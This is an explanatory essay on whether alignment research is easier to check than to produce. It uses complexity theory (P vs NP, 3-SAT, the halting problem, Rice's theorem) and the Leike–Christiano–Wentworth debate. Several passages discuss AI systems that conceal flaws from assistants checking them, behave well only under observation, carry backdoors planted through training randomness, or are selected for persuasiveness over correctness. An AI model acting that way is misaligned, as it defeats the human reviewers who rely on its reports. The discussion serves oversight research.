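# The P versus NP analogy for alignment research and where it breaks

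## P, NP and the gap between finding and checking

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, even when the systems are more capable than people. AI systems already do some of this research and may eventually do most of it. If they propose solutions to alignment, can people tell which ones are right?

For a large class of problems, anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but finding one seems to take an astronomical amount of work. The alignment researcher Jan Leike has used the conjecture behind this observation, P ≠ NP, to argue that alignment research may also be easier to check than to produce. Critics reply that the comparison assumes an exact test of success, which alignment may not have. Judging this dispute takes some complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory problems require. Here, finding means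 producing a solution, and checking means deciding whether a given solution is correct. Researchers also call finding "generation" and checking "verification" or "evaluation".

Complexity theorists mostly study yes-or-no problems, such as whether three colours are enough to colour a given map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They define the problem as the set L of all maps for which the answer is yes, and an algorithm solves L if it answers correctly on every map. Theorists measure how the number of steps grows with the length n of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it never needs more than about $n^k$ steps, for some fixed number k. Doubling the input length quadruples the work for an algorithm that takes $n^2$ steps, while adding a single symbol doubles the work for one that takes $2^n$ steps. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some polynomial-time algorithm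 solves.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates checkable in polynomial time. A certificate is extra information that comes with an answer and lets a checker confirm it quickly; for the map, it is a colouring. Formally, L is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure V and a polynomial q such that, for every input x,

$$x \in L \iff \text{there is a } w \text{ with } |w| \le q(|x|) \text{ such that } V(x,w) \text{ accepts.}$$

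In words: x is in L if and only if some certificate w of polynomial length makes V(x, w) accept.

The "if and only if" means that V accepts at least one certificate when the true answer is yes and none when it is no, however clever the certificate's author. So a person running V does not need to trust whoever supplied w. A three-colouring from a liar with unlimited computing power is as good as one from a friend, because the check covers every border on the map. This is a large part of the analogy's appeal for people who expect to receive work from AI systems they do not trust. However, the definition does not limit how much work it takes to find w.

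Every problem in P is also in NP, since V can ignore the certificate and solve the problem. The P versus NP question is whether the reverse is true. If P = NP, every problem with a quick check of this kind could also be solved quickly.

### One formula, checked and searched

The standard example is 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, and each clause joins up to three variables, or their negations, with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true.

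The formula below has four variables and eight clauses. In an assignment, 1 means true and 0 means false, so 1101 makes $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ true and $x_3$ false. The symbol ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not".

| Clause | First part that 1101 makes true | Assignments the clause rules out |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3$ | $x_1$ | 0000, 0001 |
| $\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_4$ | $x_4$ | 1100, 1110 |
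| $\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_4$ | $x_2$ | 1001, 1011 |
| $x_1 \lor \lnot x_3 \lor x_4$ | $x_1$ | 0010, 0110 |
| $\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_4$ | $\lnot x_3$ | 0111, 1111 |
| $x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3$ | $x_1$ | 0100, 0101 |
| $\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_4$ | $x_2$ | 1000, 1010 |
| $x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3$ | $x_1$ | 0010, 0011 |

Checking 1101 means reading down the list and stopping in each clause at the first part that is true. That takes 13 lookups, and no assignment could need more than 24. Finding 1101 takes more work. The clauses rule out 15 of the $2^4 = 16$ assignments, and a search that counts upward from 0000 reaches 1101 on its fourteenth try.

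With four variables the difference is trivial. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, a check takes at most 1,200 lookups, but there are $2^{100}$ possible assignments, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A machine testing a trillion assignments every second would need about 40 billion years to try them all. John D. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes a faster branching algorithm, published by Monien and Speckenmeyer in 1985, whose running time grows like $1.618^n$ instead of $2^n$. At the same speed, it would take about 25 years on 100 variables. On 200 variables it would take around $2 \times 10^{22}$ years, while a check would take at most 2,400 lookups.

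So far the problem is only to decide whether a satisfying assignment exists, but alignment researchers want the solution itself. For 3-SAT, a fast program for deciding whether an assignment exists also gives a fast way to find one. We first run the program on the formula above, and it returns yes. We then fix the variables one at a time, checking after each whether the formula can still be satisfied. The program returns yes with $x_1$ set to true, and yes again with $x_2$ also true. It returns no when we add $x_3$ as true, so $x_3$ must be false. With $x_3$ false, it returns yes for $x_4$ as true. These five questions produce the assignment 1101, and a formula with n variables needs n + 1 questions.

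3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time translation can turn any problem in NP into a 3-SAT formula, and a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives another example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a given list of 300 names is easy, since there are 44,850 pairs to look up. Without the list, nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups, and with three billion users the number of groups has more than 2,200 digits. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of problems that are equivalent in this way, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does.

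### Problems without short certificates

Adding a ninth clause, $\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3$, to the table rules out 1101 and leaves no assignment that works. Those four digits were enough to prove that the eight-clause formula could be satisfied. The obvious proof that the nine-clause formula can't be is the list of all 16 failed assignments, which doubles in length with each new variable. Many formulas have shorter refutations, but nobody knows a kind of refutation that is short for all unsatisfiable formulas.

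The class co-NP contains the problems whose "no" answers have certificates that can be checked in polynomial time. The usual example is deciding whether a formula is true under every assignment. One counterexample proves that the answer is "no", while a "yes" is a claim about all $2^n$ assignments. Showing that the nine-clause formula has no satisfying assignment is the same problem, since it means showing that the formula's negation is true under every assignment. Some of the claims people would most like to make about an AI system have this form. For instance, a single bad input would refute the claim that a system behaves acceptably on every input it could receive, but no single good input would confirm it.

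Deciding who wins a game is harder still. Suppose two players take turns setting the variables of the eight-clause formula, with the first player choosing $x_1$ and $x_3$ and the second choosing $x_2$ and $x_4$. The first player wants the formula to be true. The second player wins by making $x_2$ false, because 1101 was the only way to satisfy the formula. In general, deciding who wins such a game is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. Polynomial memory is enough because a program can play out one line of moves at a time and reuse the same space for the next. The obstacles are time and the length of the evidence. The natural proof that the first player wins is a strategy with a reply to every sequence of moves by the opponent, and for $n$ variables that strategy has about $2^{n/2}$ branches.

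Undecidable problems lie beyond all of these, because no algorithm answers them correctly on every input, whatever time and memory it has. The classic example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops. Critics of the analogy have used it as a counterexample. Gasarch's post on Computational Complexity about hard puzzles and games lists the video game Braid among those in which questions about winning are undecidable. This is shown by building levels that work like computers, so that the player can get out only if the program stops.

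### What P ≠ NP would establish

If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves 3-SAT or any other NP-complete problem. Some problems in NP are still easy to solve. If each clause is limited to two variables, for example, the problem is in P, so finding a solution takes only polynomial time, as checking one does.

Even for 3-SAT, the conjecture that P ≠ NP is about worst cases. It means that every fast algorithm fails on some formulas, but those formulas might be rare, contrived, or of no interest to anyone. Fortnow points out that P ≠ NP could be true even if neural networks and SAT solvers (programs for satisfiability problems) work perfectly well on the cases people care about. Conversely, P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use.

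The conjecture is also about growth rates, which do not determine how hard a problem is at any particular size. In the Facebook example, if the group always has 300 members, trying every group takes roughly $n^{300}$ steps for n users, which still counts as polynomial. The problem is NP-complete only when the group size can grow with the network. Nobody can work out from P ≠ NP whether a particular research problem will be easier to check than to solve with this year's budget.

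The limit that matters most for alignment is in the definition of NP. A problem belongs to NP only if its "yes" answers can be checked quickly and reliably. The conjecture adds only that finding is hard for some of these problems, so it is not a general law that checking is easier than finding. P ≠ NP establishes nothing about how the two compare for problems that have no quick check, or for questions that nobody has stated precisely enough to define a set L. Anyone who wants to apply the conjecture to alignment research has to supply the verifier V first.

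### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

As of early December 2026, nobody has published a proof that P ≠ NP or that P = NP. But research around the question has changed more in the past two months than in the previous two decades, because AI systems have started settling closely related problems.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger version of the conjecture. Under their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case on formulas with n variables. ETH implies P ≠ NP because $2^{cn}$ outgrows every polynomial. It also gives an estimate of the gap between finding and checking, since checking a solution takes time roughly proportional to the length of the formula, while finding one would take time exponential in the number of variables.

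ETH is false. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm, found by one of its models, that decides whether a formula with n variables and m clauses is satisfiable in time

$$(n+m)^{O(1)}\; 2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})},$$

as Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the core of that algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Both algorithms do more than decide, since they count the satisfying assignments. Both companies also released proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker that confirms by machine that a formal proof establishes its formal statement. Human versions followed within days, from Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who aimed for simplicity over the best bound,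 and in late November Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation.

The notation $2^{o(n)}$ means that the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. For 3-SAT to be in P, the exponent would have to come down to a fixed multiple of log n. The new algorithms are far from that, so P ≠ NP remains entirely possible. For example, if the hidden constant in OpenAI's bound is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for a formula with $2^{10{,}000}$ variables is still about 13 per cent of n. For a polynomial such as $n^3$, it would be 30,000.

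Nor does the result carry over to the rest of NP. As Fortnow explains, the best algorithms for the travelling salesman problem, which concerns the shortest tour through a set of cities, still take roughly $2^n$ steps for n cities. Translating that problem into 3-SAT blows up the number of variables. A natural translation has a variable for each pairing of a city with a place in the tour, which makes $n^2$ of them, and $2^{o(n^2)}$ steps can be far more than $2^n$. There is a weaker consequence that does hold generally, an observation of Bernardo Subercaseaux. If a standard theoretical machine can check a problem's certificates in T steps, a deterministic one can solve the problem in

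$$2^{O(T(\log\log T)^3/\sqrt{\log T})}$$

steps. Trying every certificate takes about $2^T$. So finding is always somewhat cheaper than brute force, by a margin that only becomes visible at enormous sizes.

In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider used the paper's parameter choices to work out how large an input must be before OpenAI's algorithm does anything other than exhaustive search. The version in the main text tries every assignment on any formula with fewer than $2^{10^{10}}$ variables. The version in an appendix, which achieves the stated bound, does so on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. The observable universe holds roughly $2^{266}$ atoms, so both versions would try every assignment on any formula that a computer could store. Fortnow expects no version of the algorithm ever to beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method that practical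 SAT solvers use.

The evidence for P ≠ NP now seems weaker to me, because it has always rested partly on the long failure of experts to find fast algorithms. The same kind of failure supported ETH, and a machine then found the algorithm that experts had not.

After ETH was refuted, Gasarch published a note on Computational Complexity that had been drafted two years earlier. One reason to believe P ≠ NP is the record of failed attempts to find fast algorithms. Gasarch found another reason more compelling, which is that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every other problem in NP, and lamented that ETH had no comparable support. On that view, the refutation of ETH should reduce confidence in P ≠ NP only slightly. Gasarch suggested replacing ETH with the conjecture that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^c}$ steps, which would still imply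 P ≠ NP.

### VP ≠ VNP

A result from November points the other way. It concerns arithmetic rather than true-or-false logic. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, both are sums of the same n! products, but the determinant gives half of them a minus sign. Gaussian elimination, the method students learn for solving linear equations, computes the determinant in polynomial time. It doesn't work for the permanent, which Leslie Valiant showed is as hard to compute as counting the solutions to an NP problem.

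Valiant turned this contrast into an algebraic relative of P versus NP. VP consists of families of polynomials, with a modest number of variables and modest degree, that circuits of polynomial size can compute using only additions and multiplications. VNP consists of sums of the form

$$f(x) = \sum_{e \in \{0,1\}^m} g(x,e)$$

where g is in VP and m is polynomial in the size of the problem. The string e runs through exponentially many possibilities, much as a certificate does in NP. The determinant is in VP and the permanent is in VNP, and VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no circuits of polynomial size.

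On 23 November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released another about four hours later, both with Lean versions. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds. Anthropic's proof shows that a circuit for the permanent needs at least $2^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})}$ gates, and OpenAI's gives the same bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. This is enough to prove VP ≠ VNP because a polynomial $n^k$ equals $2^{k \log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually overtakes $k \log n$ for any k. The best known circuits have about $2^n$ gates, so the number needed may be far higher than the proofs show.

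This does not settle P versus NP, as Fortnow explains. The closest counterpart of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary computation concerns counting solutions, and it is weaker than the statement about NP that theorists want. The algebraic result does not imply even that counterpart, because circuits that can only add and multiply may be much weaker than ordinary programs. They are also easier to analyse. One can test whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero by feeding it random numbers, since a nonzero polynomial of modest degree rarely comes out as zero. The analogous question about a simple circuit of "and" and "or" gates is NP-complete. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, relays comments from *New Scientist* in which Tom Gur of Cambridge called the advance far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, while Varun Kanade of Oxford said that P versus NP still needs new methods.

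### When a proof might come

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, was 97 per cent confident before October that P ≠ NP. The refutation of ETH lowered that to 95 per cent, and the proof that VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96. These changes are small for two of the largest results in the field's history, which fits the view that neither bears directly on whether P = NP.

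The expected date of a proof has moved closer. In early October OpenAI released solutions to hundreds of open problems, and Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, took some comfort that P ≠ NP was not among them, "surely not for lack of trying". That comfort was gone by 25 November, when OpenAI had just proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about $n^{2.25}$ arithmetic operations and no fewer. Aaronson had never expected a lower bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP itself. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports feeling for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

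Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, and does not expect to live to see a proof "by man or machine". In the post of 3 December, Fortnow argues that a proof must show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and that theorists barely understand why neural networks succeed. Fortnow compares pointing language models at the problem to getting many cavemen to cooperate on a trip to the moon. A commenter named Patrick objected that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematics in months, so Fortnow is in effect confident that people would have failed for centuries.

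The objection has some force, especially since Fortnow admitted in November to having failed to imagine, as recently as 2022, that AI models would be finding proofs within five years. But the technical point about VP ≠ VNP still holds: the methods that worked for algebraic circuits do not yet work for ordinary programs. Nobody has good grounds for confidently predicting when P ≠ NP will be proved. The date matters less for alignment research than it might appear to, since a proof would confirm what Aaronson and Fortnow already believe about problems whose solutions can be checked quickly, and would not add any problems to that class.

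## The case that alignment research is easier to check than to do

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike, then at OpenAI, argued that checking is easier than finding across most of human activity, and offered the conjecture that P ≠ NP as one of five kinds of evidence. The essay uses this principle to support a plan for getting AI systems to do alignment research.

### The automated alignment researcher

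An earlier post by Leike, *Alignment MVP* (2022), gives the motive. People can currently solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and a complete solution to alignment may be beyond their ability. Leike therefore proposes the smaller goal of building a "minimal viable product", an AI system aligned and capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can. Its first job would be to make its successor better aligned than itself.

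Such a system could be narrower than a general-purpose assistant. It would not need much knowledge of biology or physics, an internet connection or long-term goals of its own. It also would not compete with commercial products, so its developers could accept a slower or more expensive system in exchange for safety. But its research would shape the next generation of AI, which a power-seeking system could exploit to gain power. Leike's rule is to distrust the output and discard whatever people can't rigorously evaluate.

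In July 2023, in Daniel Filan's interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike described a new group at OpenAI that would pursue this plan with a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. The group aimed to work out how to align superintelligence by mid-2027. AI systems would take over 99 or even 99.9 per cent of the tasks in alignment research. Leike gave some version of the plan an 85 per cent chance of success, up from 60 per cent a year earlier.

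How much this would speed up research depends on the cost of checking. Suppose AI does a share a of the work, checking a piece costs a fraction c of what doing it would cost, and a fraction p of the AI's work is good enough to keep. If human time is the only bottleneck and the checks are never wrong, research speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-a) + ac/p}.$$

If a is 99 per cent and all the AI's work is worth keeping, the factor is about 50 when checking takes a hundredth as much effort as doing, and about 9 when it takes a tenth. If only a tenth of the work is worth keeping and checking takes a tenth as much effort as doing, the gain disappears. So Leike can allow that AI may be somewhat worse than people at producing research, as long as checking takes little enough effort to make up for it.

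### Using AI to help with the checking

Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their output, which stops working when people can no longer judge the output. Leike proposes recursive reward modelling, in which developers train an assistant on a task that people can judge, then use it to help people judge a harder one. For instance, if a model writes a large program, a second model can point to a suspect line and give an input that makes the program fail. A person can then confirm the bug with much less work than it would take to find it.

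Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, sorted tasks into levels. People can judge level-one tasks unaided. They can judge level-two tasks with help from an assistant that has learned only level-one tasks, and so on. Level two would include all alignment research whose flaws people could confirm once someone pointed them out. Leike thought this would already help a lot, but said a core difficulty is knowing which level a proposal is on.

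This asymmetry resembles the one between NP and co-NP. A confirmed flaw certifies that a piece of research is bad, but no matching certificate shows that it is good. When the assistant reports nothing, the research may be sound, or the assistant may have missed a flaw or concealed it. Leike's team tried to measure whether models detect problems they don't report. They trained a model to tell flawed answers from sound ones, then counted how often a similar model mentioned the flaws when asked for a critique. A large gap between the two would mean that models could detect problems they were not reporting. The gap was surprisingly small, though it did not shrink as models grew. In a related experiment on summaries, critiques from a model helped people find 50 per cent more flaws. As Leike acknowledges, the task was not hard for people and the model was not superhuman, so the result is encouraging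 mostly about level one.

### Five kinds of evidence

Formal problems are the most rigorous of Leike's examples but also the narrowest, because they apply only to the parts of alignment research that people can state as mathematics. Leike describes a useful AI system that takes a formal statement and returns a proof or a counterexample. A proof checker can confirm the result, but not whether the theorem describes the AI system people are worried about.

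Leike argues that games are easy to judge because an audience has to be able to follow who is ahead, and hard to play well because otherwise nobody would stand out. This explanation is right, but it is also a reason to discount the example. People invented games with clear winners and kept the ones that spectators could follow, whereas nobody chose the alignment problem for being easy to score. Even in games, the difficulty of checking depends on what the checker has to decide. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can tell who won a finished game. Leike concedes that evaluating a position is harder, and proving who would win from it with perfect play can be harder still. An alignment proposal is more like a position than a finished game, since the outcome is known only after somebody builds the system.

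Consumer products are more relevant to alignment because evaluating them involves judgement. Buyers can compare smartphones far more easily than they could build a better one, even on vague qualities such as how nice a phone is to hold. But they can also try the phone and read reviews by people who have owned it for a year. Leike contrasts this with nutritional supplements, which often lack the ingredients on the label or contain contaminants. Buyers can't detect these problems without a laboratory, and the market is often full of poor products. An AI system that behaves well only under observation would be more like a supplement than a phone.

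In employment, the evidence that work is easier to check than to do comes from competition between employers. A company can't spend as long assessing its employees as they spend working. If these quicker assessments carried no information, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and companies that skipped assessment should be outcompeting the rest. They apparently aren't, which shows that assessment is better than nothing, but not that it is reliable enough for alignment. An employer judges a person over months of varied work and can survive many mistakes, while someone deciding whether to train a very powerful AI system by a new method may have to be right about one result.

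Academic research is the closest comparison. Leike admits that non-experts often make the funding decisions, that a lot of poor work gets funded, and that researchers have learned to chase citation counts. Still, reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS spend a tiny fraction of the time on a paper that its authors do, and they agree well above chance. But two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, and Leike claims only that checking is easier than doing when the task is to write a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

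Leike says that none of this implies that alignment research is easier to check than to do, but he counts it as evidence. If reviewers had agreed no better than chance, sceptics would have held that against the plan, so the reviewers' agreement should count in its favour. That is correct, but it doesn't settle how strong the evidence is. Leike also told Filan that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do, though not *easy* to evaluate. A check that is easier than the work saves labour. For safety, it must also catch the flaws that matter, and a check that takes a hundredth of the effort can still miss them.

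### Where Leike says the principle fails

Some tasks are easier to do than to check. Signing your name is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Putting a picture of a dog through a hash function is easy, but telling whether a given string came from a picture of a dog is very hard, because the function scrambles a file into a string that nobody can feasibly turn back.

The dog picture is less of a problem than it looks. Anyone with the original picture can hash it again and compare the strings, so the picture is a certificate, and the check is hard only because the producer has withheld it. An audience member at Leike's talk pointed out that digital signatures are very hard to forge without the secret key, yet everyone can verify them. So the difficulty of checking depends partly on what the producer has to hand over. Leike applies this to AI-written code that relies on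 some number being prime without offering evidence. He thinks people should throw the code out, even though the number may well be prime. This would discard some correct work, but Leike thinks automated alignment research could tolerate the loss.

Deliberate deception is a more serious exception. Go programs that beat every human player still lose to simple tricks designed against them, so strong judgement on ordinary cases does not guarantee good judgement on hostile ones. The 2022 essay gives an example from AI research, in which an attacker can plant a backdoor in a model (a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) by controlling only the random numbers in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this attack could read the training code carefully and find nothing wrong.

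Leike also leaves open whether checking code is easier than writing it when nobody is allowed to run it. Programmers normally test a program by running it, but if it might attack the computer it runs on, someone has to review it first, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding a well-hidden flaw. Leike cites Rice's theorem, which implies that for any non-trivial question about what programs compute, no algorithm can give the correct answer for every program. But the theorem is about arbitrary programs, and reviewers can refuse code that isn't written in a form they know how to check.

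The everyday examples differ most from NP when someone is trying to deceive the checker. In NP, it doesn't matter who supplies a certificate. But people who judge phones, employees and conference papers depend on most manufacturers, employees and researchers not trying to sabotage them. The everyday evidence is therefore strongest for AI systems that people already have reason to trust, which are the ones that least need checking.

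### If nobody could check it, nobody could be convinced

Leike also argues that if alignment research were no easier to check than to do, a person who solved alignment could not convince anyone else, because others could not tell whether the solution was any good. Every developer of advanced AI would then have to find a solution independently. In the 2023 talk, Leike called that prospect "kind of rough and also weird" and took it as a reason for hope.

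The conclusion would be rough if true, but that is no evidence against it. It may be true, and parts of the field already look a bit like what it describes. Leike writes that alignment researchers largely disagree about whether any given piece of conceptual work is real progress, and he told Filan that the lack of consensus is good evidence that the problem is hard.

Scientists in established fields do convince one another, which gives some support to the view that alignment research is easier to check than to do. But they don't rely only on checking results. They have learned the same methods, so a colleague's reasoning is familiar, and they know whose earlier work held up. They can also keep questioning an author for years. An AI system could answer questions and build up a record too, but a good record on problems that people can check may be a poor guide to its work on problems they can't.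 And if developers train a system to produce proposals that reviewers like, they select for persuasiveness as well as correctness, far more intensely than a human career does. People could therefore be right to accept a proposal from a colleague that they should not accept from an AI.

The argument also doesn't show that convincing anyone would be impossible if checking a solution were no easier than finding it. A second developer could still check the solution by doing as much work as it took to find. That would remove the speed-up from automation, but a handful of developers could still share a solution.

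Part of the argument still holds despite these objections. Sceptics who reject AI-written alignment research solely because nobody can evaluate alignment research, but who still rely on human theorists, have to explain how human research could help when nobody could evaluate that either.

### Christiano's case from delegation

In discussions on the forum LessWrong in 2022, Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued from experience of research and development that checking is much easier than finding in virtually every field. A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new idea they couldn't have come up with, even before it is formalised. Physicists can confirm that quantum mechanics explains the known experiments far more easily than they could have invented it. Christiano thought the same was true of philosophy and of ideas about alignment,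 especially if the people proposing them have to justify them convincingly, though his evidence for this was less objective.

These are better comparisons than smartphones because the person checking is a specialist, but they come with conditions. Christiano's checker of software can use the program and gets clear explanations and good tests from its author. Someone checking a machine-learning result often needs the code or an independent replication as well as the paper. Engineers test a new chip by running it. In most of these examples, the checking relies partly on real-world results, which Leike worried people might have to do without.

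Christiano was more guarded about alignment in particular. He placed it somewhere between fields like mathematics, physics and computer science, where recognising a good answer is far easier than producing one, often even without a formal statement of the problem, and fields where everything rests on complicated judgements and searching for clever arguments doesn't help much. He also thought that the various strands of alignment differed a lot. Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between strands more explicitly in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Much alignment research is empirical and looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate because people can do little except think about it. On this view, the case for delegation could succeed for experiments on existing models but fail for arguments about what a much more capable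 system would do.

In *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who disagrees with Christiano, attributes to him the stronger belief that checking solutions is generally easy, so delegation generally works. Several commenters rejected this description. One replied that what matters is whether checking is easier than doing. A refrigerator may have faults that its buyer never notices, but that is an argument against delegation only if the buyer could more easily have made a better one. Wentworth told another critic that AI is different because a single property that is both necessary for survival and hard to check would be enough to block delegation. The two replies are compatible, since delegating research to AI could be enormously productive and still fail on that one property. Another commenter notes that Christiano withdrew from public discussion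 after joining the US government, so these statements may not reflect his current views.

### Leike's position in 2026

By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic and more optimistic than ever, but for somewhat different reasons. The main evidence in *Alignment is not solved* is that models became better behaved during 2025. Anthropic measures this by having one AI system try to provoke misconduct in another while a third judges the result. The improvement matters for checking alignment research because a researcher's work is much easier to check when the researcher isn't trying to deceive anyone. Leike calls the measurement very imperfect but the best available.

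About checking itself, the essay is more cautious than the one from 2022. Leike's team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which are difficult and have no clear standard of success, and made little progress. Leike counts automated alignment research among them. The proposed way round is to turn parts of the research into something measurable. In weak-to-strong generalisation, for example, researchers use a weak model to supervise a stronger one and calculate the "performance gap recovered":

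$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{score achieved} - \text{weak model's score}}{\text{strong model's best score} - \text{weak model's score}}.$$

If the weak model scores 60, the strong model could reach 80 with perfect supervision, and the method gets it to 75, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. An AI system can work on raising that number without anyone having to judge whether its idea is profound. Where no such number exists, Leike suggests writing a marking scheme and refining it until it is hard to game. Between 2022 and 2026, the closest model for checking alignment research shifted from peer review towards scoring results.

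Leike also expects people to be able to understand the work of a roughly human-level automated researcher, because alignment research is their own field. When he wrote the essay, Anthropic's Claude models were writing almost all of his team's research code, and models since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had passed the team's interview on research ideas. The hardest part to automate may be research taste, the ability to tell which ideas are worth pursuing. Leike suggests compensating for weak taste by letting the models try many things, filtering the findings and repeatedly replicating the most interesting ones.

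When good findings are rare, a check is a useful filter only if it wrongly passes very few bad ones. Suppose that 10 findings in 1,000 are sound, and that a check passes all of those and 5 per cent of the others. About 50 unsound findings get through along with the 10 sound ones. A second check with the same error rate would cut the 50 to two or three, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first check's. A reader commenting on the essay doubts that they would be. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, while copies of one model, or closely related models, may all make the same one. The reader adds that even routine work involves many small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people could not confine their checking to a few fuzzy steps.

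## The objection that checking can be harder than making

In the LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth argues that people wrongly conclude from P versus NP that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one, because they look only at problems in NP. Solutions to those problems are easy to check by definition, so saying that checking them is easier than finding them is, in Wentworth's words, "a less impressive claim".

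The post then gives a task where checking is harder than making. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since one that prints "hello" and ends will do. But the halting problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

To see why, suppose such an algorithm, D, existed. Given the code of any program p and an input x, D would always correctly return whether p halts on x. We could then write a program G that takes the code of any program p and uses D to check whether p halts when given its own code as input. If D returns yes, G loops forever, and if D returns no, G stops. Suppose we run G on its own code. If D returns yes, G never stops, and if D returns no, G stops. D is wrong in both cases, so it can't exist.

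The halting example changes the task, as several commenters complained. In 3-SAT, finding and checking both concern a given formula. In the halting example, the maker picks the program, while the checker has to handle every program. The same change would make checking look harder than making in 3-SAT too, because anyone can choose the assignment 1101 and then write clauses that it satisfies, but a person who receives only the formula has to search for a satisfying assignment.

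Halting programs also have certificates. If a program stops after 5,000 steps, the number 5,000 is a certificate, since anyone can run the program for that long and watch it stop. The halting problem is outside NP because no computable formula limits how large this number can be for a program of a given length.

Programs that run forever would have been a better example for Wentworth to use. An endless loop takes two lines to write, but no system of certificates can cover every program that never stops without also covering some that do. If one could, we could decide whether any program halts, which is impossible, by running it while searching for its certificate, because eventually either the program would stop or the certificate would turn up.

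### Recognising a product of two primes

Checking can be harder than making even when an algorithm for checking exists. One commenter on Wentworth's post suggested semiprimes, which are numbers with exactly two prime factors. Making one takes a single multiplication, such as 101 × 103 = 10,403. Someone given only 10,403 can check it by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on, but no prime divides it until 101, the twenty-sixth. This method always works eventually, but larger numbers soon require too many divisions to be practical. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) describes recovering two 1,000-digit primes from their product as practically impossible, while checking them takes a split second.

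So the difficulty disappears if the maker provides the factors, as it does with Leike's hashed picture of a dog. A number that isn't a semiprime also has a certificate, the full list of its prime factors, because computers can quickly test whether a number is prime.

### Rice's theorem

No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. Rice's theorem, which Leike cites when discussing code review, extends this limit to any property of what a program computes, unless all programs have the property or none do.

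Another LessWrong post, *design implement and verify*, describes a program that adds two numbers, a and b. It first simulates another program, T, for a steps. If T has halted by then, it returns a + b − 1; otherwise it returns a + b. If T halts after exactly a million steps, the sums are right when a is below a million and wrong otherwise. The program therefore adds correctly on every input only if T runs forever, so an algorithm that could tell whether any given program adds correctly could also decide halting. Similar constructions work for "never deletes a file", or for "never deceives the user" if someone could define deception exactly.

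Rice's theorem applies to what programs do, not how they are written. An algorithm can easily determine whether a program contains loops. It can also determine whether a program halts within five steps by running it for that long, an example from the Alignment Forum's entry on the theorem. Since a program without loops or recursive calls always halts, a checker who accepts only such programs will never accept one that runs forever. Someone building a calculator needs only one program that adds and doesn't have to classify all the others.

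### The exchange with Christiano

Christiano replied to Wentworth that most people get the intuition that checking is easier than making from ordinary experience, such as reviewing papers, and not from complexity theory. He compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. The worker can make a twelve-inch pile. If the worker instead delivers a pile 6.0000001 inches tall, the customer would need very precise instruments, and would have to decide exactly what "tall" means, to know whether it qualifies. But the customer can ask for a taller pile. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts, and gets one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, can send it back.

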